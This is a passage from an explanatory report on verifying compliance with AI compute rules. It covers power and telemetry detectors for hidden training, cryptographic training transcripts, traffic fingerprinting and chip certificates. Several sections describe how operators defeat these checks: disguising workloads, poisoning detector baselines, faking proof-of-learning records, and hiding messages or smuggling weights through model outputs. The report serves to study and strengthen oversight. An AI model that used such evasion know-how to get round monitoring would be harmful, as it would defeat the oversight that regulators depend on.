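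The classifier also worked on types of chip missing from its training data, identifying undisguised workloads with at least 99 per cent accuracy. This is useful for a regulator, who could not collect examples from every new chip before it went on sale. A classifier trained on only one type of chip did much worse, especially when it was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on one built for data centres. All the chips were Nvidia's, and the largest group had only eight, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on other makers' chips or in clusters of thousands.

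Chips also have performance counters, which record events inside the processor in much greater detail. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check which model a chip is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy from 24 counters, but collecting the data added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. A one-minute computation would take 13 to 54 minutes. WAVE's accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 98.2 per cent, because telling one kind of inference from another is a different task. The overhead rules out continuous monitoring with these tools, but a verifier could still use them for spot checks.

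New hardware could reduce the overhead of detailed monitoring. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an average overhead of 4.6 per cent for a design that adds small checks to the chip. They intended it to detect interference with a program and did not test it on hidden training.

### Operators who hide training

All three groups that built detectors for hidden training also tried to defeat them. For each study, the table shows how the detector performed against the most effective disguise and what the operator gave up to use it.

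| Signal | Without disguise | Against the best disguise | Cost of that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows detected, 87% of runs after a day | 93% more computation for the same result |
| Current at one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 34–69% of training speed |
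| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected | Not reported |

In each of the five rounds of Rahman and Tajdari's contest, they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The first version was trained only on undisguised work and missed some disguises completely. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. In a harder test, they left one family of disguises out of its training. The classifier then detected 95.2 per cent on average, excluding two families designed by someone who had studied it, for which it detected 87 and 43 per cent. It did best on training runs spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent, probably because the traffic between chips provides more evidence. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, which needs thousands of chips.

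Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule checks for the dip in current when the chip updates the weights. They added it after finding that their classifier struggled with one disguise, so the 98 per cent result does not show how well the method would handle a disguise they had not foreseen. An operator who knew about the rule might find a way around it. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector either, which is a reason for caution about the 188 successes out of 188.

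A disguise that makes training much slower may not be worth using. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, which would lengthen the 29-day run in the previous section to between 40 and 94 days. In the facility study, another disguise required 267 per cent more computation and worked less well. But Kimpson and colleagues measured these overheads on a model with 30 million weights, and they don't know whether the same overheads apply to frontier models. Overheads this large might deter a company, though a government that wanted a secret model badly enough might accept them.

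### False alarms when hidden training is rare

Suppose a regulator applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 10,000 workloads, 20 of which are hidden training runs. The classifier recognises 98.9 per cent of such runs, so it catches nearly all 20. It also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the other 9,980 workloads, or about 305. Only 6 per cent of the roughly 325 workloads it flags are hidden training runs.

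The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

p · r / [p · r + (1 − p) · f],

where p is the share of workloads that are hidden training, r is the recall (the share of hidden training that the classifier catches), and f is the false-positive rate. In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, more than 60 per cent of the runs were training, and 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct. The classifier in the example is exactly as good. The share of real alarms falls from 97 per cent to 6 only because training is so much rarer.

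Such a classifier is still useful for deciding where to look. The 325 workloads it flags include 20 hidden runs, whereas a regulator picking 325 at random would expect to find less than one. But 305 innocent customers would face an investigation, so the next step has to be simple and discreet, such as asking the customer for an explanation. If disguise reduced the share of hidden runs caught to 43 per cent, the regulator would find about nine, miss eleven, and still have 305 false alarms.

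The regulator can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more training. A regulator looking for covert training would probably accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to annoy its customers.

False alarms add up when many chips are monitored continuously. Monitoring Kimpson's single chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 an hour, too many to investigate separately, although one alarm is too little to estimate the rate reliably. A verifier could combine alarms from chips working on the same job.

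### A second signal and longer observation

Suppose the regulator applies a second test to the 325 flagged workloads, and this test catches 96 per cent of training with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If its errors are independent of the first test's, both tests will flag about 19 of the hidden runs and three of the innocent workloads, so most of the remaining alarms will be real.

The two tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Inference run in batches with a regular cycle could resemble training in readings from both a power meter and the chip's own power sensor. A second signal is most useful if it measures something the first does not. Rahman and Tajdari measured the electricity a desktop computer drew from the wall during 49 workloads and compared it with the power the GPU reported. Ordinary AI and scientific work used 68 to 80 watts outside the GPU. Some disguised training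 used 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy. A cheap smart plug detected this extra power use, which did not appear in the chip's telemetry.

Watching for longer also helps, because a frontier training run lasts for weeks and has to escape detection the whole time. But the verifier can't rely on a single alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent for each five-minute window and the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent site raises at least one alarm in a day is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94 per cent.

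Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence across windows. For each window, they calculate p, the probability that an innocent site would score at least as high, and convert it into a factor of 1 / (2√p). They multiply the factors together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five of these in a row are enough. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the method raised three false alarms.

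Against the best disguise, the method flagged 44 per cent of training runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. The windows of one run resemble one another; if they had been independent, almost every run would have been flagged within a day. Some runs happened to have a cycle that the disguise hid well all day, and for 25 of the 200 runs, watching for longer would not have helped.

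An innocent site can also be misjudged. If it runs the same harmless, training-like job every day, it will keep looking suspicious, and more observation will only make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. Someone then has to find out what the job is.

### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. Software that the operator controls normally collects chip telemetry, so a dishonest operator could make up readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

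How serious this is depends on who is hiding the training. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the machine underneath, so the cloud company can trust the readings it takes itself. An operator who owns the data centre controls everything, including the software that reports to the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections for that case:

- the chip must supply the readings in a way that the operator's software cannot alter;
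- it must sign each reading together with a fresh number from the verifier, as in a location check;
- the machine must prove that it is running the approved monitoring program, because an altered one could label everything as inference.

Chips that seal their own records could provide this, but not soon. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which needs similar protection, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

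In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for timing and memory signals that remain informative when the verifier can't trust the chip's own counters. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the probes for these signals still run on the operator's hardware.

An outside meter avoids the problem because the verifier owns it and the readings never pass through the operator's machines. It needs a seal that shows tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes on individual chips would also require inspectors on site almost continuously. A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to guard, which is the main reason to measure power at the facility level despite the weaker signal.

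Even with an outside meter, the verifier still needs recordings for comparison. In Kimpson's method, these come from the operator's own chips. If the recordings leave out a declared type of work, the program raises alarms almost constantly, and the verifier knows that something is wrong. But if the operator manages to run some training while the verifier is recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working perfectly. In one test, including training in about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to stop the program detecting one kind of hidden run. The verifier can check the program by running known training on the chip, but this would not have exposed the fault in that test, because the program still recognised ordinary training. The verifier therefore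 has to know what the chip was doing during the recordings, which an outside meter can't establish.

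## How an operator can prove what was computed

A verifier needs records that the operator can't change afterwards to establish what a chip was computing. Some rules depend on details that no power meter could measure. A government might ban training on instructions for cyberattacks, or require a model to stay below a certain score on a test of weapons knowledge. A legal training run and an illegal one can use the same chips and amount of electricity, and differ only in their data.

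*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for enforcing such rules. Chips record traces of their work, and operators have to explain those traces later. The system relies on cryptographic commitments to stop operators from changing their explanations to suit the inspection.

### How a commitment works

The operator commits to some data by giving the verifier a hash, or fingerprint, of the data. If the operator later has to produce the data, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

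Suppose a tiny model has three weights: 3, 1 and 4. A toy hash adds the first weight, ten times the second and a hundred times the third, then takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is 413 and the remainder is 25, so the operator gives the verifier the number 25. If the operator later claims that the weights were 3, 1 and 5, the sum is 513 and the remainder is 28, not 25, so the verifier can tell that the claim is false.

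The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so a dishonest operator could easily find other weights that also give 25, such as 5, 2 and 0. Real hash functions are much safer. SHA-256, for example, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

Nobody can work backwards from such a hash to the data either. But if the data could only be "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the data before hashing it. A model's weights don't need this protection because there are too many possibilities to try.

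### Shavit's scheme step by step

Shavit treats the company that trains the model and the operator of the chips as one party. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. Large models are spread across many chips, so each copy contains only part of the model. The operator stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
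2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints of the whole model from different stages.
3. The operator gives the verifier hashes of the transcripts and says which transcript explains each hash the chips recorded.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.
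5. A neutral group of computers repeats parts of the matching training runs and compares the results with the operator's checkpoints.
6. If a transcript passes, the same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules. They can add up the computation, examine a sample of the data or test the finished model.

In the first step, the chip has to copy its memory at random moments because an operator who knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The physical inspections are necessary because Shavit doesn't expect a chip's own security to withstand a government that can take the chip apart. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. An operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

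### How many chips to inspect

An inspected chip provides evidence only if it took part in the forbidden run and recorded the weights after the run had passed the legal limit. In Shavit's example, each chip records the weights once every ten days on average, so the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips secretly continues a run on 10,000 of them for 30 days after passing the limit. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 9.5 per cent chance of holding evidence of it, and inspecting 24 chips gives a 91 per cent chance of finding some. If the secret run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 240 for a similar chance.

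Shavit also estimated how many inspectors an international inspectorate would need. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, they would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. The estimate assumes that the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the inspectorate would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips by 2026. If they were as fast as the chips in Shavit's estimate, the number of inspections would roughly double.

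These figures apply only to runs that reach twice the limit, because Shavit's calculation doesn't guarantee detection below that point. A run that stopped just after crossing the limit would leave almost no incriminating copies. To catch every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a government could set the system to look for runs above half that amount.

A harder problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to identify which work to record, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. The classifiers described in the previous section might now help, but an operator can try to fool them. The scheme would also not cover chips already sold without the necessary security features.

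### Who repeats the training and what they see

Operators are unlikely to let a verifier copy their weights and training data. Shavit therefore proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, run by a third party or under joint supervision. It has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and chooses the segments to check. The operator loads the actual data, code and checkpoints, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and reports only whether the operator passed. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the data, though it may learn a few measurements, such as the distance between two checkpoints.

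Repeating the training doesn't give exactly the same weights, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic build up. The hash of the new weights would therefore not match the old one, so the cluster has to compare the weights themselves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error as

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / d,

where W is the operator's checkpoint, Ŵ is the result of repeating the segment, the bars mean the distance between the two, and d is the average distance the weights moved during the original segment and its repetition. If the weights moved 10 units and the repetition ends 0.1 units from the operator's checkpoint, the error is 1 per cent. The verifier has to tolerate at least the error that honest operators produce, which leaves room for cheating on a smaller scale.

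Repeating every training run in full would require as much computing power as all the developers used between them. The verifier can check random segments instead. If a share f of the segments is false, and a check always exposes a false segment, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks will find one about 95 per cent of the time.

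The operator has to store a checkpoint for every segment. If a run has 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the training, but 10,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each take up 10 petabytes. Dividing the run into 1,000 longer segments would reduce the storage to one petabyte, but 300 checks would then repeat 30 per cent of the training.

Random checks are also unlikely to find something rare. If the operator put all the forbidden training into one of the 10,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier needs a way to pick out segments that look suspicious using little computation.

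### Proof-of-learning

Step five of Shavit's scheme adapts a method that *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced for disputes over who owns a model. The owner keeps the checkpoints from training, and a verifier repeats selected segments of the training run. The paper argued from experiments that a thief would need as much computation to fake the record as the owner had used for training.

Other researchers then found ways to fake a proof-of-learning with less computation. An operator can cheat by choosing starting weights that make the desired result easy to reach, inventing training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or filling gaps in the record with checkpoints that never came from training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theoretical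 understanding of how training works.

Enforcing a treaty is harder than settling an ownership dispute. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but a government that has secretly trained a forbidden model may be willing to spend twice as much to hide it. The government also has the true transcript, which it can use as the starting point for a false one. Shavit acknowledged that no known method was both efficient and secure enough for enforcing a treaty.

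An operator could lie by claiming that the recorded weights were the random starting point of a run that had not yet begun. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring operators to generate starting weights with a public program and a short number, called a seed, so that anyone can reproduce them. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret. An operator who has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests may decide that lying is too risky.

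### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues developed tests that are cheap enough to run on every segment. They rely on the fact that a model fits the text it has just trained on slightly better than other text. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where held-out text is text that the operator kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0. Before the model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage might also be 3.0, so M is 0. Just afterwards the loss might be 2.8, so M is 0.2. The advantage then fades as training continues. A verifier who knows the claimed order of the data can check whether M rises at the right checkpoints, without repeating any training. Checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging two real ones failed this test.

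A second defence fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash, together with a small random number, as the seed for both. Changing one character in the dataset would give different starting weights and a completely different order. An operator can't write documents that steer the weights towards a chosen result, because nobody knows what the weights will be when training reaches those documents.

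The researchers tested these defences on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The new tests used 1 per cent of the data and would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier decided to repeat. By the formula 6 × N × D, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

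The tests are better at detecting missing data than extra data. They could distinguish honest segments from ones in which the operator had skipped only 5 per cent of the declared data. But a verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a document that nobody has declared. Repeating the segment exposes the extra data, even when it makes up only 5 per cent of the segment and is a different kind of text, such as computer code. The verifier can look for suspicious segments by checking where the weights moved unusually far, but the operator can hide this sign by also skipping some declared data.

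Choi and colleagues say that an operator who added a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. A ban on a small set of dangerous documents would therefore be much harder to enforce with this method than a rule about the bulk of the training data. The method also can't detect backdoors that need only a few examples or a small change to the weights.

It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the operator can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't produced yet. This gap is more serious now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models.

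Choi and colleagues tested a version in which the verifier receives the training data, code and weights. They suggest moving the process to a neutral cluster like Shavit's. The cluster would need hardware that could repeat parts of the original run, which may be difficult if the operator uses chips that nobody else can buy.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A transcript covers only the work an operator declares. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording hashes of all data passing between a data centre and the outside world. This would make undeclared work less useful, because a secretly trained model has little value if neither its weights nor its answers can leave the building.

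The design is for data centres that answer customers' questions with a language model. Networks divide data into packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other technical details. A gateway on every outside connection would overwrite the parts of the header where an operator could hide a message, and release the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry a message either. It would also compute hashes of the packets' contents, and the verifier would receive only those hashes.

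Later, the verifier would pick some hashes and ask the operator to send the matching questions and answers to a separate verification cluster, which would run the questions again. By the same sampling formula, if the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one of them 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic there was.

Each side trusts its own parts of the gateway and checks the other side's parts using a copy of the signals from optical splitters, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. To overwrite the headers, they need random numbers that neither side can choose. Each side commits to a random bit, and then both reveal their bits. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither side can control the result because each had to commit before seeing the other's bit.

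Hashes of very short messages could reveal customers' answers. If every packet contained a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and match each packet's hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

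By one estimate, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of records a year, and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's records would cost about €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures assume a very wasteful format, with one token in each packet, and a sensible format could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

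Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. But commercial devices already do similar work at full speed, such as those that stock exchanges use to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

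The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Someone has to make sure that nobody carries out a hard drive or sends data by radio or through the power lines. The gateway also can't stop hidden work whose result is very small, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could send about a kilobit a day just by choosing when to fake hardware failures.

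### Checking a model's answers

The verification cluster needs a reliable way to check that the declared model produced a given answer. Rerunning the question isn't enough, because the software chooses each token at random. An operator could use that randomness to hide a message in ordinary-looking answers, or to pass off another model's answers as the declared model's.

The remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance with a seed. The three tokens from the start of the report, for example, have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. If the seed gives 0.80, the second token is the only correct choice. But if the seed gives 0.67001, a tiny rounding difference between two chips can change the choice from the second token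 to the first. The verifier has to tolerate such differences, and the operator can exploit that tolerance.

Cankaya and colleagues cite work by Rinberg and colleagues, who tested this kind of check on a model with 30 billion weights. The check cut the information an operator could hide by a factor of more than 200, to about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, that still adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips run at full capacity and the operator controls every answer, but it is still by far the largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues found in their design.

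The leak would close if the verifier could reproduce every calculation exactly. Much of today's software already allows this if the hardware, the software version and the batch of questions processed together are the same. DeepSeek has also published software that gives identical results even when the other questions in the batch change, apparently with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record all these details, and the verifier would need the same type of chip or a program that imitated it exactly.

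### Chips that certify their own work

Verifiers would need much less of this equipment if chips could produce trustworthy records of their own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "workload certificates", which a chip would sign to confirm that particular code and data had produced a model, or that a particular model had produced an answer. Unlike the attestations that enclaves use, these certificates would have to form a complete record of what the chip did, because otherwise an operator could delete the certificate for a forbidden run.

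Such a chip needs secure boot, which prevents it from starting with system software that the approving party, usually the manufacturer, hasn't signed. Nvidia has already used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some chips. An open-source program can produce a limited kind of workload certificate, but Baker and colleagues give no measured overhead for a complete system. The problem of identifying weights and data that the operator has disguised is still unsolved.

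A more drastic version would make chips block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. The chips would then enforce the rules even in a data centre that inspectors hadn't found. But whoever issued the licences could shut down lawful users, including a rival country's whole AI industry. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting each country issue its own licences while the verifier watches.

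The main weakness is hardware security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a highly certified Intel security component. Intel also reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, so fixing a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. If the United States and China were checking each other, each would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or tampered with. Baker and colleagues think current chips are unlikely to be secure enough.

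The table compares the methods. The overheads are mostly estimates, and none of the tests involved a frontier training run.

| Method | What it can show | Overhead | Largest test | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's scheme | Which training runs the monitored chips took part in | Not measured | None | Sound firmware, physical inspections, a chip registry and a neutral cluster |
| Proof-of-training-data | Whether a model learned from most of the declared data | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | Training a model with 124 million weights; checkpoints of one with a billion | A verifier who may see everything, or a neutral cluster |
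| Traffic fingerprinting | Whether declared work explains what left the building | Storage costing under 1% of the data centre | Software simulation | No other way out, and a verification cluster |
| Repeating answers | Whether the declared model produced an answer | The cost of rerunning the sampled answers | A model with 30 billion weights | The declared weights, the seeds and closely matched hardware |
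| Workload certificates | Everything a chip computed | Not measured | A limited open-source version | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and its resistance to tampering |

### Six layers for an international agreement

A government that limits its own AI development will want strong evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two parts. The verifier has to check that declared work obeys the rules, and also that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They describe six "layers" of verification:

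1. security features inside AI chips, such as those needed for workload certificates;
2. network taps, which record the data that chips exchange so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work;
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with the repetition of declared work;
4. programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. intelligence gathering by national agencies.

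In principle, each layer could deal with every part of the problem on its own. The third, for instance, would find undeclared work by accounting for all the computing a data centre could have done. Suppose an operator says that a training run took all its chips ten days. If the verifier repeats parts of the run and calculates that an efficient operator would have needed only seven, the chips could have spent the other three days on undeclared work. The verifier therefore has to know how fast the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Kimpson and colleagues found that rerunning the declared work also makes power readings far more informative.

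Network taps and sensors could work with existing chips, so operators might not have to replace insecure ones. The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. If 50 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. But a government would choose the staff of a secret project for their loyalty and could threaten their families, so the real chance might be far lower. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

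They call the six layers "largely independent", so a failure in one shouldn't undermine the rest. That seems overstated for the second and third layers, which would both probably use trusted clusters to analyse or repeat the operator's work. An operator who secretly controlled those clusters could defeat both layers at once.

Baker and colleagues based their analysis on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not been built or tested. They expect operators to be able to get around the three technical layers until research has progressed much further. If the evidence were ambiguous, the verifier could ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks or call for a pause in the data centre's work. An operator who refused to cooperate would be breaking the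 agreement, even if the verifier never proved that forbidden training had happened.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined where such a system would fail first. They compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, and sorted the measures by purpose: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips within the system, and finding hidden ones. The proposals focus most on the monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider misuse of those chips preventable, partly because a government could cut the power to a data centre it couldn't verify. But that would also stop harmless work, which most of the methods above are meant to let continue.

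Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure rests on this single test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre, and they can't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

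A lower limit is therefore easier to exceed with hidden chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 would need nearly eight years. But one of the eight proposals, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s in a container could reach in about 290 days.

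## Whether monitoring can respect privacy

Every check on what chips are doing gives somebody information that the operator or its customers would otherwise keep to themselves. How much this matters depends on whose information it is. Suppose a hospital rents chips from a cloud company and fine-tunes another company's model on its patients' records. "Privacy" then covers four interests:

- the personal data of the patients;
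- the hospital's trade secrets, such as a plan to sell a diagnostic service;
- the developer's weights and methods;
- state secrets, if the same building also does work for the armed forces.

A monitoring design can protect one kind of private information and expose another. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that monitoring software on chips should collect only a few facts, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether training has passed a compute threshold, and never the training data. That would keep any patients' records in the training data out of the monitor. But the weights are the developer's most valuable secret, so the software would have to record only hashes of them, as in Shavit's scheme.

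Even the amount of computing used to train a model can be a secret. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that leading developers increasingly withhold this figure, from which competitors and rival governments could work out how much they would have to invest to reproduce the model. Cloud companies often keep the location and capacity of their large data centres secret too.

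### What each method discloses

The table shows what each method discloses when it works as intended and nobody steals the records.

| Method | What it discloses | To whom | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Names, owners, contact and payment details | Cloud company, and the government above a threshold | Customers, including named individuals |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Cloud company, and a regulator that asks | Customers |
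| Location checks | Rough position of each chip, and whether it replies | Manufacturer or verifier | Owners of chips, including governments |
| Power meter for a whole site | Total load, and when large training runs start and stop | Verifier | Operator, and any customer that fills the site |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Kind of work, and possibly the model's architecture | Verifier | Developer |
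| Chip telemetry | Kind of work, memory use, volume of data moved | Cloud company or verifier | Customer or developer |
| Hashes, with repeated training | A pass or fail and a few measurements; the full data enters a neutral cluster | Verifier | Developer, and people in the training data |
| Hashes of network traffic | Volume of traffic; sampled questions and answers enter a verification cluster | Verifier | Operator and the model's users |
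| Monitoring of individual queries | What people ask and what the model answers | Company running the model, and possibly a regulator | Users |

Monitoring individual queries is the most intrusive of these methods. *Beyond Training* points out that it affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. It would also provide little certainty about how a hostile government uses a model. The paper rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds none adequate when a highly capable state is running the model.

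### What physical readings reveal

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, tested how much power readings reveal, even though a power meter records electricity and not data. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable while the GPU ran a neural network.

A network computes in steps, such as multiplying by a table of weights or setting negative numbers to zero. The GPU finishes each step before it starts the next, so its current drops briefly between steps, and so does the magnetic field around the cable. Each kind of step also produces its own pattern. The researchers trained a program on labelled recordings of 500 networks, and it then identified the step behind a reading with 96.8 per cent accuracy. Other programs estimated the dimensions of each layer, and a final calculation adjusted the estimates so that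 each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

The researchers recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. In a separate test, they rebuilt ResNet-101, a well-known image classifier, from its recording and trained the copy on the same data as the original. The copy classified 91.9 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 91.6 per cent for the original.

The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the numbers in the calculation, so a recording in this experiment revealed neither weights nor inputs. Such a recording would not have exposed the hospital's patient data, but it would have revealed the architecture of the developer's model, information that Anthropic withholds even from the METR team with "employee-like access".

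These were older GPUs running fairly small networks, and the method worked best when the researchers had trained it on the same type of chip. A frontier model spread across thousands of chips would probably be harder to reconstruct, but a language model repeats nearly identical layers many times, which gives an eavesdropper more chances to measure each one.

On simpler hardware, physical signals can reveal the numbers used in a computation. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered a small network's weights from signals such as power use and electromagnetic radiation. Once they knew the network, they could recover an input from a single measurement. They worked with small embedded processors, which do few calculations at once, so a reading can reflect a single number. A GPU does thousands at once, so their signals blur together, though a better sensor might still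 extract some information.

How much a probe reveals depends largely on how often it takes a reading. Maia and colleagues' sensor took 47,000 readings a second, and they say the shortest steps would have been hard to capture with a slower one. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier for detecting training still worked well at about 39,000 readings a second, but that is close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues' sensor exposed the architectures. The site-wide meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second and measures thousands of chips together, which is far too coarse to show individual layers.

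A slow meter can still give away trade secrets. Suppose a competitor learns that a site with 10,000 chips completes one training step a second. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, a step takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the competitor guesses that each step processes four million tokens, the formula for training computation gives

N ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ / (6 × 4 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹,

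or about 170 billion weights. The guess could be badly wrong, but the competitor doesn't need to guess when the run began and ended.

### Design choices that limit disclosure

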